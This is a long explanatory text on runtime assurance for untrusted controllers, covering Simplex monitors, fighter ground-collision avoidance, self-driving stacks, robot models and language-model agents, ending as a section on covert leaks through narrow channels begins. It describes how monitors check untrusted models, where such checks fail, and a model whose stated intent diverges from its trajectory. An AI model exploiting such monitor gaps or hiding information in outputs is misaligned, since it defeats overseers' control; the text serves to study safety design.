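A type check can confirm that a steering command is a number between −30 and 30 degrees, but an angle in that range can still steer a car into a wall if it comes at the wrong moment. With ACAS Xu, engineers tried to prove in advance that neural networks never give certain kinds of bad advice. Runtime assurance instead uses a small trusted program to check an unverified network's commands while the vehicle is moving. A simpler controller takes over before it is too late to keep the vehicle safe.

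### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, by the computer scientist Lui Sha. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the principle with a sorting task. In the example, engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, change or delete anything. A short program then checks whether the result is in order, and a timer limits the wait. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and the same argument would hold if a person did the fast sorting.

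Vehicle commands are harder to check, because no quick test can establish that a steering command is correct. Simplex therefore judges a command by the state it would lead to. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and as recoverable if the trusted controller, starting there, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour is in an admissible state, since it hasn't hit anything, but not in a recoverable one.

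Each cycle has four steps:

1. The sensors report the current state, x.
2. The untrusted controller proposes a command, u.
3. The monitor uses a physical model, F, to predict the next state, F(x, u).
4. If the predicted state is in the recoverable set, R, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise it sends the trusted controller's command, b(x).

In symbols:

command sent = u if F(x, u) ∈ R, and b(x) otherwise

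If the system starts in R, it never leaves, because a command that passes the check leads to a state in R, and the trusted controller keeps the system there by definition. This holds whatever the untrusted controller does, so it can be a neural network, a person or a program that an attacker has taken over. *S3A* (2012) uses Simplex against malware in an industrial controller and describes a version that puts the monitor and the trusted controller on a separate chip.

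*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee depends on the monitor and the trusted controller running correctly. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, relax the requirement on the controller. Their fallback can be an unproved neural network because the system checks the network's plans during operation. The general method is to keep the last complete plan that passed the check and follow it if the fallback can't find a new safe one.

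### A car and a wall

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, illustrate the rule with a car driving straight at a wall. In a version with invented numbers, the car can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the monitor runs every half second. At speed v the car needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop, so it is in a recoverable state at distance d if

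d ≥ v²/10

Suppose the car is 32 metres from the wall and moving at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. It needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it is safe for now.

| Proposed command | Speed after half a second | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 16 m/s | 24.3 m | 25.6 m | brake instead |
| Hold speed | 15 m/s | 24.5 m | 22.5 m | pass |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 12.5 m/s | 25.1 m | 15.6 m | pass |

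If the controller holds its speed now and proposes to hold it again half a second later, the monitor rejects the second command, because the car would end up 17 metres from the wall and need 22.5 metres to stop. The brakes come on instead, 24.5 metres from the wall, and if they stay on, the car stops 2 metres short of it.

The result depends on the accuracy of the model. If the road is wet and the brakes manage 4 m/s² instead of 5, the same car hits the wall at 5.4 m/s, or about 19 km/h. A careful designer would calculate R for the worst road the car may drive on, but the car would then brake earlier than necessary on dry roads. R is a one-line formula for a car, but for an aircraft with many interacting variables, engineers can often prove only that some smaller region is recoverable, so the monitor takes over too early. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction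 from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats this as the main constraint on a good switching rule.

The switch can also flip back and forth, which engineers call chatter. Suppose the monitor returns control as soon as a proposed command passes, and the controller always proposes to hold its current speed. The brakes slow the car to 2.5 m/s, at which point holding speed for half a second is safe, so the monitor returns control. The controller's next command fails the check, the brakes come on again, and the car stops 0.75 metres from the wall. The proof still holds, but a real system that switched like this all day would wear out its brakes and frighten its passengers.

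One remedy is to latch the switch, so that the trusted controller keeps control until the system meets a separate condition for release. Another is to replace the switch with a filter. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that send the safe command closest to the proposed one, under a rule that limits how fast the vehicle may approach the edge of the safe region. These filters intervene gradually but require more computation than a switch.

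### Judging a command without its reasons

The monitor can predict the car's motion because the command is a number with a physical meaning, such as "2 m/s²", that it can put into the equation of motion. If the controller could instead send "speed up a little if the road looks clear", the monitor would have to interpret the command to predict what the car would do, and that prediction would be as hard to trust as the controller.

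This separation also lets engineers change the untrusted part without repeating the proof. The Robotarium, a laboratory that Hobbs and colleagues describe, lets outside researchers submit code to drive its small robots. Instead of checking the code beforehand, its operators use a filter that changes the robots' commands only as needed to prevent collisions.

The Boeing 777 is an older example. According to Sha, complex control software written for the aircraft normally flies it, while a second controller uses Boeing 747 control laws with over 25 years of service. The newer software is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions the second controller can handle.

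### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

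Auto GCAS, which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16s in 2014, treats the human pilot as the untrusted controller. The system stores a model of the terrain, not a map of recoverable states. It keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares that path with the terrain plus a safety margin. If the path reaches the margin, the system starts the recovery, then gives control back once the aircraft is clear. The only manoeuvre is a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull, so engineers could verify it in advance and pilots know what to expect.

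Hobbs and colleagues report that preventing collisions ranked third among the design requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". For example, the system must not act during landing or refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. The designers worried about needless takeovers because one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

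To find out which takeovers count as needless, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground from various angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers decided that a takeover is needless if it could have come more than 1.5 seconds later and the aircraft would still have cleared the ground. At 400 knots, an aircraft flies about 300 metres in that time. Few systems have such a precise standard for interrupting a person, and this one was possible only because physics determines the last moment at which a recovery can work.

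The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system (Auto GCAS) has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while *Auto GCAS*, from its developer Lockheed Martin, reports 12 saves and 13 pilots saved. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the collisions in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, which account for three-quarters of F-16 fatalities. The F-35 received the technology in 2019, and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, expects more than 3,200 F-35s to have it eventually. Auto GCAS provides the best operational evidence for runtime assurance, but the "untrusted controller" it checks is a trained pilot, who is much more reliable than a new neural network.

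### Learned pilots on the X-62A

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA programme, put neural-network agents in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, when the X-62A flew its first dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

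The agents had learned in simulation, and DARPA (2023) acknowledged that the first flights differed somewhat from the simulated ones. Engineers therefore had to change the agents often. Over the 21 flights, they altered more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, sometimes retraining an agent overnight to fly the next morning. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's "safety trip system" with letting them fly revised agents within hours without raising new airworthiness problems. Verifying each version by traditional means would have taken far longer.

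The flights provide less evidence about how safe the arrangement is. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that two pilots sat in the cockpit throughout, so the automatic limits were never the only protection. DARPA has also kept the outcomes of the dogfights secret. And 21 flights are very few compared with the standard for commercial aircraft, which requires engineers to address any catastrophic failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours.

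### A standard for untrusted functions

The standards organisation ASTM first approved F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), allows an aircraft to contain a "complex function" that was not developed to normal aviation standards, such as a neural network or a part made for cars. Trusted components surround this function: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions, and a switch.

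The standard requires designers to calculate where the protection works. If D₁, D₂ and so on are the sets of conditions in which each recovery function is safe, and M₁, M₂ and so on are those in which each monitor can detect trouble, the coverage is

(D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

The aircraft may use the system only inside this region. If a drone's only recovery is to land at once, and its monitor relies on a camera that fails at night, the region covers only daylight flight over places where it can land. Designers must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The standard recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing frequent switching, but leaves the figures to the designer.

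Hobbs and colleagues regard the standard as a near-term path to certification. The X-62A's agents still had no such path in April 2024, when the commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School told Breaking Defense (2024) that no route existed to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning. Even if an aircraft uses an architecture described in a standard, an aviation authority still has to accept the evidence for that aircraft.

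### What a robot's message types leave out

Many robots run on ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, a free set of tools for passing messages between programs. A developer writes each message's schema in a short file. The standard velocity command, Twist, has six 64-bit floating-point numbers, three for speed along the three axes and three for rotation around them. The message is 384 bits, far more than any of the narrow messages in the language-model designs, but a monitor can check it easily because it can put the numbers directly into an equation.

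The type guarantees six numbers and little else. By convention the speeds are in metres per second, but the type doesn't record the unit. If one program sends 10 as a speed in kilometres per hour, the receiver will drive the robot 3.6 times too fast. The type also sets no maximum speed, and it allows the special value "not a number", which programs produce when they divide zero by zero. A monitor that blocks speeds greater than 2 will let this value through, while a monitor that passes only speeds of at most 2 will block it, because both comparisons are false. The second monitor follows Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for listing what may pass.

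ASTM's input manager checks incoming values in two stages. It first looks for problems such as bad syntax and missing numbers, which the standard likens to type checking. It then tests whether the values make sense. A compass reading may arrive as a 32-bit integer, which has over four billion possible values, although a heading runs only from 0 to 360 degrees. A reading of 90 degrees is within that range but should still raise suspicion if the aircraft was heading due west a tenth of a second earlier.

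Timing is another gap. A correct command that arrives two seconds late may be dangerous, and ROS 2 handles deadlines through separate settings that the developer must choose. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework that makes timing part of the program. Each component has a fixed period, such as 10 milliseconds, and exchanges typed messages on named channels. The developer pairs an untrusted controller with a trusted one and chooses how often the monitor runs. The compiler checks, among other things, that both controllers send on the same channels and run at least as often as the monitor. It then generates the monitor's code.

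SOTER's monitor doesn't look at the proposed command at all. It considers every command that the controller could send:

switch to the trusted controller if Reach(x, ∗, 2Δ) ⊄ S

Here Δ is the monitor's period, S is the safe set, and Reach(x, ∗, 2Δ) is the set of states the system could reach from x within two periods under any commands. Looking two periods ahead gives the trusted controller time to act.

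In the car example, this caution means that a monitor checking every half second has to take over 44.9 metres from the wall. In the worst case, the car accelerates at 2 m/s² for a full second, travels 16 metres, reaches 17 m/s and needs another 28.9 metres to stop. Checking every tenth of a second reduces the takeover distance to 26.8 metres. If the message allowed accelerations up to 4 m/s², the half-second monitor would have to take over at 53.1 metres. A tighter limit on commands therefore lets the untrusted controller drive closer to the wall before the monitor takes over, provided the type or the validator enforces that limit.

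SOTER limits rapid switching between controllers by returning control to the untrusted one only when no command could take the system out of S within the next two periods. In a test with a drone flying between four points, the untrusted controller alone took 10 seconds and risked collisions, the trusted one alone took 24 seconds, and the protected combination took 14 seconds.

In longer simulations, which covered 104 hours and about 1,500 kilometres of flight, the untrusted controllers flew the drone more than 96% of the time, and the trusted ones took over and averted a possible failure 109 times. The drone still crashed 34 times. In each crash, the monitor had switched correctly, but the operating system had failed to run the trusted controller in time. The proof holds only if every component runs on schedule, which ordinary operating systems don't guarantee. Desai and colleagues believe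 that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes. They also assumed fixed, known obstacles, no wind and accurate position estimates. A perception contract would have to guarantee the accuracy of those estimates. Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues later moved the framework to ROS and tested it with several simulated robots (*SOTER on ROS*, 2020).

### Agents without a braking distance

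These systems work because they have a fallback known to be safe, a short horizon, a model that predicts what a command will do, and a state that instruments can measure. Language-model agents meet some of these conditions, depending on the job.

| Condition | Car near a wall | Sending email | Writing code | Giving advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe fallback | brake | save the message as a draft | keep the last working version | decline, though silence can do harm |
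| Short horizon | seconds | a reader may act days later | a fault may surface months later | effects may take years |
| Predictable effect | laws of motion | delivery, but not the reader's reaction | partly, by running the code in isolation | hardly at all |
| Measurable state | position and speed | the mailbox, but not what recipients now know | files and test results, but not hidden faults | the conversation, but not the person's situation |

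Code comes closest, because an agent can work on a copy of a project inside a sandbox, and a trusted program can run the tests and discard the copy if they fail. This is similar to Sha's sorting example, but a test suite is a much weaker check than confirming that a list is in order. Almost every state is recoverable inside the sandbox, but that is no longer true once the code runs on real systems, because restoring an earlier version doesn't bring back a customer's deleted records or make a leaked password secret again.

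Email has a good fallback, because leaving a message as a draft is usually harmless, but it has almost no recoverable region, because a sent message can't be recalled. A designer can create a small one by holding each message for ten minutes so the user can cancel it. The monitor can also check facts that don't depend on anyone's reaction, such as whether a recipient is in the company directory, but it can't calculate whether a sentence will offend a client or give away a negotiating position.

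The lack of a model also makes needless takeovers harder to avoid. Auto GCAS can wait until the last 1.5 seconds because it can calculate when waiting longer would be fatal. An email monitor cannot calculate such a deadline, so it must interrupt when an action merely looks suspicious, often needlessly. Each interruption may require only a click, but too many lead to the careless approvals that also weaken CaMeL.

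Advice meets almost none of the conditions for this kind of check. A medical chatbot can always refuse to answer and tell the user to see a doctor, but that may be the wrong response to someone having a heart attack who asks whether to call an ambulance. No instrument measures how much danger the person is in, and no equation predicts what they will do with the answer. A fixed list of vetted replies would not solve this, because a vetted reply can still be wrong for this person.

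## Interfaces inside self-driving cars and robot models

In the example of the car and the wall, the monitor had the exact distance to the wall. In a real self-driving car, another component supplies that distance, and if the distance is wrong, the monitor may approve a fatal command. The messages between a car's components therefore matter as much as the final check. In recent years, developers have replaced many typed messages with learned vectors, whose entries have no assigned human meaning. Several developers have kept typed messages alongside the vectors for checking.

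### The driving stack

Self-driving software traditionally consists of separate components, which NVIDIA lists as object detection and tracking, trajectory prediction, and path planning and control. Each component passes a typed message to the next.

| Message | Typical content | What engineers can test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | images, laser distances, radar echoes | timing, calibration, missing values |
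| Object list | class, position, size and speed of each object | agreement with labelled recordings |
| Predicted paths | where each object may be over the next few seconds | agreement with what the object then did |
| Planned trajectory | the car's own positions and speeds over the next few seconds | physical limits, road edges, distance from other road users |
| Commands | steering, braking, acceleration | range, timing and predicted result |

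The object list is one of the easier messages to test. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to car makers, points out that two people looking at the same scene will agree on whether there is a car ahead. Engineers can therefore run the detector on recorded drives and count its errors. They can't count a planner's errors this way, because two sensible drivers may disagree about whether to yield at a junction. The safest plan also isn't always the best, because on a street lined with parked cars, a vehicle that allowed for a child dashing out at any moment would have to crawl and would hold up traffic.

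Mobileye instead holds plans to a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced. One rule sets the minimum gap to the car in front:

gap = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to react. In the worst case the rear car accelerates at a until it reacts and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B. If both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 m/s², the gap is 29 metres. If the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s², the gap rises to 40 metres. Mobileye wants regulators to choose such values, because they set the balance between caution and traffic flow.

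A program can apply this rule to any planner's output, because the rule needs only speeds and distances. But the program can't check the gap to a car that the detector has missed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* estimates that it would take over a billion hours of driving to show directly that dangerous misses are rare enough. It proposes building three sensing systems that use different technologies and following the majority. If each system misses a danger with probability at most p, the majority misses it with probability at most 3cp², where c is 1 for independent errors and larger for errors that tend to coincide.

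Suppose p is one in 100,000 per hour, a rate that engineers could check with a few hundred thousand hours of recordings. With c = 1, the majority's rate is at most three in ten billion. With c = 10, the bound is three in a billion, which no longer meets the target. Heavy fog can raise c because it can affect a camera and a laser sensor together.

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 uses a similar vote, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). Software computes safety limits separately from each sensor channel, and the car switches to a fallback trajectory if its state violates two or more of them. Braking on any single sensor's signal would be more cautious but would cause too many false stops, about three times as many with three sensors, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. Such votes depend on typed messages, because a program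 can compare three sensing systems only if their outputs use the same terms.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records almost second by second what the software computed. The board found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her, and it also criticised Uber's safety culture. The software record also shows a failure between two components.

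Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the positions recorded before the change.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
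|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

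The system tracked the woman from 5.6 seconds before impact but never predicted that she was walking across the road. Her earlier positions mattered for that prediction. In an example with invented numbers, an object 8 metres to the left of the car's path, and 6.6 metres to the left a second later, is approaching at 1.4 metres per second and will reach the path in less than five seconds. Without the earlier position, the system could not distinguish the object from a parked bicycle.

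The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because Uber's design did not account for jaywalkers. It could still have used the woman's measured speed to predict that she would cross if it had consistently classed her as a pedestrian, but it never classed her as one.

A correct prediction would still have been useful 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first classed the woman as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay where she was. The car was then about 50 metres away. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², building up at no more than 5 m/s³, and within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 miles an hour.

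The fault was a rule that made an object's position history depend on its class, which was the least certain field in the message. The interface had room for the history, since a few past positions take up very little space. Uber later changed the software to keep the history when the class changes. Typed messages make such a fault fairly easy to test for, because an engineer can take a recorded object, change only its class label partway through, and check whether the software loses the object's speed. They also let the investigators identify the step that failed.

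Because of another interface problem, a backup system, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, was off whenever Uber's system drove the car. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brake module had no rule for choosing between commands if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking system on. The system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

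Uber's own emergency logic detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second to guard against false alarms, without alerting the operator. After that second, braking within the permitted limit could not prevent the collision, so the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

A monitor that checked Uber's plans against Uber's object list would probably not have acted much sooner. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around an object that it treated as stationary, and the plan would have been sound if the object really had been stationary. Volvo's system would have used its own radar and camera, so it would not have depended on Uber's object classes. A check on the plan can catch perception errors only if it has a separate source of information about the road.

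### From typed fields to learned vectors

A fixed list of fields also leaves out things that no engineer thought to include. A pedestrian standing at the kerb may have the same class, position and zero speed whether she is looking at her phone or leaning forward to step out. A designer can add fields for gaze and posture, but there are always more details to add. A learned vector avoids this work because training determines what it contains. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* suggests that Waymo, the robotaxi company, represents each object by such a vector.

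Joining the components also changes what they learn. A detector trained separately learns to draw accurate boxes around everything, including objects that don't affect the drive. End-to-end training uses errors in the final trajectory to adjust every earlier part of the network, so perception improves where it matters for driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that unified designs can reduce mismatches between components. Waymo also found its older specialised modules hard to maintain.

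UniAD, which won the best-paper award at a leading computer-vision conference in 2023, was an influential early example. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) describes how it put perception, prediction and planning in one network and connected them through learned vectors called queries. Its developers trained each module on its own task and optimised them all together, so the network still had recognisable parts. They tested UniAD only in open loop, by comparing its plans with recorded drives. A bad plan in such a test never changes what the car encounters next, so the results don't show how well the system would drive.

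In a more recent comparison, *UniTeD* (2026) scored 2.8 points higher with perception and planning joined than with separate parts, on a 100-point scale that combines safety, progress and comfort. The paper attributes the gain to removing an information bottleneck and reducing the build-up of errors from one stage to the next. This supports the case for learned links, but the result comes from one design on one benchmark, and the two versions differed in joint training as well as in the link.

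The main argument against end-to-end training concerns rare events. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua constructed cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training meaningful modules separately. The two researchers, who lead Mobileye, returned to the subject in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), which analyses a small network trained mostly on a common situation with two equally good responses and occasionally on rare situations with only one right response.

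Each rare example pushes the network in the right direction, while each common example pushes it in a random direction because the data record only one of the two good responses. After T training steps, a situation with probability p has contributed a signal of about pT, against noise of about √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The signal exceeds the noise only when T is greater than about 1/(dp²), so a situation ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many steps.

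Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also calculate that reducing errors a hundredfold could take 10²⁰ times as much data. They assume that error falls with the 0.1 power of the amount of data, and they attribute this figure to the Chinchilla study of language models. The power fitted in that study was about 0.28, which gives a factor of roughly 14 million. Even this is discouraging for a company that plans only to record more driving. But the argument applies to learning by imitation, and developers can generate rare situations in simulation. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua themselves say that end-to-end learning can still work.

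A system trained end to end can still pass typed messages between its components. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that these can include lane maps, object lists or candidate trajectories, and treats where to place such interfaces as the main design question. The largest developers have answered that question in different ways.

### Waymo: one model with readable outputs

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end whose components exchange learned vectors. The model also outputs a structured description of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. One component combines camera, laser and radar data for fast reactions. A slower vision-language model uses general knowledge to interpret images and adds signals about unusual scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn around if a vehicle is burning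 ahead, even though the lane is clear.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate, AI-based onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it, acting as a hard backstop. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate and that relying on a single end-to-end system adds risk (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026).

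Engineers can still compare Waymo's object lists with recordings, and a program can check the trajectory, but engineers can't read the vectors that connect perception to planning. Suppose a child is in the road. If the object list includes the child but the planner doesn't react, the check can reject the trajectory. If the list omits the child but the planner reacts, the car still brakes. But if the list omits the child and the planner doesn't react, a check that relies on the list will approve the trajectory.

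That last case is the worrying one, because the vectors and the object list come from the same perception network and may share its mistakes. Waymo doesn't explain in either of its accounts whether the validation layer interprets the sensor data independently. The layer is also partly learned, so nobody can inspect it line by line as they could a small piece of trusted code. Waymo's record of more than 200 million driverless miles is strong evidence for the system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes.

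### NVIDIA: two stacks in one car

NVIDIA runs an older, modular driving stack alongside a newer end-to-end model. A diagram of its Halos safety system (NVIDIA, 2025) shows either a validated plan or a fallback plan going to the controls. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, reports that the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses this arrangement and that the older stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. The car received the best overall score of 2025 from Euro NCAP, Europe's vehicle safety programme, but that score covers the whole car, including its crash protection.

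Nearly all of the classical stack can still be tested, because its components exchange typed messages. NVIDIA describes the surrounding guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions with defined bounds. A stack with its own sensing could also catch a pedestrian the learned model missed, which a check on the model's object list could not.

The weak point is the decision to switch. According to TechInformed, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that an evaluator returns control to the simpler system when confidence is low. A neural network can have high confidence in a wrong output, so this protects the car only if the evaluator also tests the plan itself. The simpler system may also be least capable in situations the learned one handles poorly, such as when a police officer is directing traffic by hand, and stopping may be the best it can do there.

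### Mobileye: advice in a fixed form

Mobileye restricts its slow reasoning model the most. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) explains that the model interprets complicated scenes but produces no trajectories. It sends the planner "structured semantic guidance", while a faster system with formal safety layers controls everything critical. TechTime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* gives driving more conservatively, not overtaking, and preferring to yield as examples of this guidance.

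This design resembles the scheduling assistant with its 63 slots. If the guidance comes from a short list, engineers can simulate the planner's response to every item, even items that make no sense in the scene. A bad recommendation should then make the car slow or awkward at worst. But the slow model can't recommend an unusual manoeuvre that the planner lacks, even if it is the right one.

Mobileye also has a design, called Primary–Guardian–Fallback, for combining sensing systems whose outputs aren't yes or no. Majority voting can fail for such outputs because three systems may produce three different paths. In this design, a guardian checks whether the primary system's path is safe, and the car takes the fallback's path if it isn't. The guardian's output is one bit, while the path it checks contains much more information. A dangerous error then requires at least two of the three systems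 to fail, though this helps only to the extent that their failures are independent.

### Robots with a slow and a fast model

Robot makers use two layers of models mainly for speed. A model large enough to work out what "clear the table" involves is too slow to control a hand, so it guides a smaller, faster model that does. The large model can send the smaller one a choice from a list, a phrase or a learned vector.

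*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn et al., 2022) describes SayCan, a Google system that gave a robot a list of 551 skills, such as picking up a particular object. A language model scored how well each skill's description fit as the next step, and a second model estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from the robot's current position. The robot carried out the skill with the highest product of the two scores. Choosing one of the 551 skills conveys at most 9.1 bits. In a mock kitchen, the robot chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of instructions but completed only 74%, so choosing the right skills did not guarantee that the robot would carry them out successfully.

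More recent systems often use words as the interface. π0.5, a 2025 model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the pillow", before generating the movements for it. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, also from 2025, one model plans a task and sends instructions in ordinary language to another, which uses them and the camera images to control the robot. A person can read these instructions, and a monitor can stop the robot when one of them looks dangerous. But testers can't try every phrase, and the same phrase can produce different movements in different rooms.

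Figure, which makes humanoid robots, chose a learned vector as the interface in its Helix model in 2025. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters updates the vector seven to nine times a second. A network with 80 million parameters uses the vector and camera images to control the robot's upper body 200 times a second. Figure trains the two together. Even a vector with only 100 entries of 16 bits each could carry 1,600 bits, more than a 200-character message, and nobody could look up what it meant. Conventional software can still check the output, by limiting the speed, force and range of each joint.

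Shentu, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared words with vectors as ways for a language model to pass goals to a controller in *From LLMs to Actions*. Their method, Latent Codes as Bridges, adds a special token to the model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the software passes the vector computed for it to the controller as a goal. The model can still write text. In simulations of pushing blocks around a table and operating drawers and switches, this method did better than designs that sent the controller only words, including some that used the much larger GPT-4V as the planner.

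They argue that some tasks, such as a dance routine, are hard to break into steps that words can describe. That is plausible, but their comparison changes more than the amount of information. Training can pass corrections back through a vector far more easily than through a choice of words, so the vector's advantage may come partly from training the two layers together. The comparison also doesn't show how a carefully designed typed message would perform, such as one giving the controller an object, a grip and a target position. Separate experiments address how much capability language models lose when narrow links connect them.

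### When a readable message sits beside an unreadable one

A hybrid can look easier to verify than it is. One example is NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter driving model that developers can use to train smaller models for cars. According to NVIDIA, a reasoning component interprets the cameras, and a second component converts its internal representation into a trajectory. The model can also return a written explanation and a "meta-action" from a defined set, such as yield, stop or change lanes. These outputs are useful for finding faults.

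But the trajectory comes from the internal representation, so approving the meta-action doesn't by itself limit where the car goes. The model could output "yield" and produce a trajectory that doesn't yield. One way to test whether a readable message influences behaviour is to change the message and see whether the behaviour changes too. If replacing "yield" with "accelerate" leaves the trajectory as it was, the message isn't influencing the trajectory.

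NVIDIA suggests that an evaluator could compare the trajectory with the stated intent. A trusted program could do this in the car and reject, say, a "stop" whose trajectory never slows below 10 m/s. The commentary would then constrain what the car does. But this check works well only if the meta-action is accurate. On 94,000 clips, Alpamayo's meta-actions for speeding up and slowing down scored about 62 out of 100 for overlap with the correct labels, and those for steering scored about 75. A car that rejected every mismatch might often reject a good trajectory because of a wrong meta-action. These scores also don't measure how often the model acts against its own stated intent.

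Checking the trajectory directly is usually more effective, because the car has to follow it. *SafetyNet* (2021) measured the effect on a learned planner in simulation. A fallback layer rejected trajectories that left the road, came too close to other road users or required impossible steering. With the layer on, collisions fell by 95% and close calls by 40%, while overly passive driving rose by 29.5%. Collisions stayed near zero even with less mature versions of the planner, which is good evidence that safety depended on the check and not only on the planner. But the layer checked many trajectories against predicted movements of other road users, so a bad prediction like the one in Tempe could still cause a wrong result.

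This problem is harder for robots, because fewer of their mistakes can be detected from the geometry of a movement. For example, a limit on gripping force can keep a robot from crushing a glass, but not from handing it to a toddler.

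## How much a narrow channel can leak, and how much harm that allows

The checks in cars and robots test whether a message is safe to act on, but a message that passes can still carry information the designers never intended. A component that knows a secret can hide it in an ordinary number, and whoever receives the number can recover the secret. A narrow interface limits how much information can leak this way, but even a small leak can do great harm.

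### A bill that carries a secret

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants the results without the program passing the data to the program's owner. If the program does its job badly, its wrong outputs are evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

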